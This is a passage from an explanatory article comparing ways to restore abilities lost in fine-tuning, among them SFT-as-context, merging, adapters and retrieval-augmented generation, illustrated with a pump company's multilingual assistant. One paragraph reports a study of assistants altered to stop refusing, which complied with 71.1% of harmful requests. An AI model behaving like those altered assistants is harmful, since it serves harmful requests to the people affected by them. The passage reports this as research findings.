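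The most common failure came from small parent models such as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which often copied out only the final number and so broke requirements like using a particular word. On MathIF, the 7B models scored 7.5 points below the parent in instruction following, compared with 1.8 for the 32B models. The wording of the prompt matters too, as the share of replies that met every requirement fell from 45.8% to 36.1% without a second copy of the task at the end.

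The method is also poor at restoring refusals. Tang and colleagues paired seven assistants with versions that other people had altered to stop them refusing. The originals complied with 17.4% of harmful requests and the altered versions with 71.1%. When shown the altered version's answer, the originals complied with 62.3%, which closed only 16.4% of the gap. The alteration wasn't supervised fine-tuning, but a company whose fine-tuned model refuses less than it should can't rely on the original model to correct this.

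A model other than the fine-tuned model's parent can also write the final answer. On English meals, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had an average error of 17.4, and a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B had 16.5. When Gemini was given Qwen's answer, its error fell to 14.1. A company can therefore pair a small model of its own with a large one whose weights it can't obtain.

### Leaving the weights alone

The pump company could also have avoided the damage by using retrieval-augmented generation instead of fine-tuning. When a question arrives, a search program finds the most relevant passages in the service manuals and copies them into the prompt, and the original model answers from them. The model keeps all its abilities because its weights don't change, and when a manual changes, the company only has to replace a file.

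None of the repair studies compared its method with retrieval on the same questions, but SFT-as-context gives some indirect evidence because it also adds text to the prompt of an unchanged assistant. Adding an English answer hardly reduced the share of replies in the user's language. English passages from a manual might therefore do little to stop the assistant from replying to the mechanic in German, although they would be longer than the added answer.

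Retrieval can fail if the search doesn't match a German question to the right English page. It also slows every reply because the model must process the retrieved passages first. The parent model will also tend to rely on these passages, so an outdated manual would probably cause errors, just as false social norms in the prompt did for Arif and colleagues' models even before fine-tuning.

A removable addition is a compromise between retrieval and full fine-tuning. For questions about pumps, the company could attach a LoRA adapter or, as in *ReasonCACHE* (2026), a set of trained vectors placed before the prompt, then remove it for everything else. That protects other users, but the damaged version would still answer the mechanic's question.

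| | Training needed | Extra work for each reply |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | A second round, with the parent as teacher | None |
| ORPO or TLPO | A second round, with a check for the wrong language | None |
| Merging | None, only tests to choose α | None |
| HyperRepair | A hypernetwork for each model family | A small side network |
| SFT-as-context | None | A second model and a second reply |
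| Retrieval | None, and no fine-tuning either | A search and a longer prompt |

The best approach depends on whether the missing knowledge is written down somewhere. The right grease for a bearing is in the manual, so the company should try giving the parent model the manual page in its prompt before training anything. No document lists the carbohydrates in every meal a person might describe, and training cut the nutrition models' error to half that of their parent models. For a skill like that, retrieval can supply reference tables but can't replace the training, so the developer will have to choose a way to restore the abilities that training damaged.
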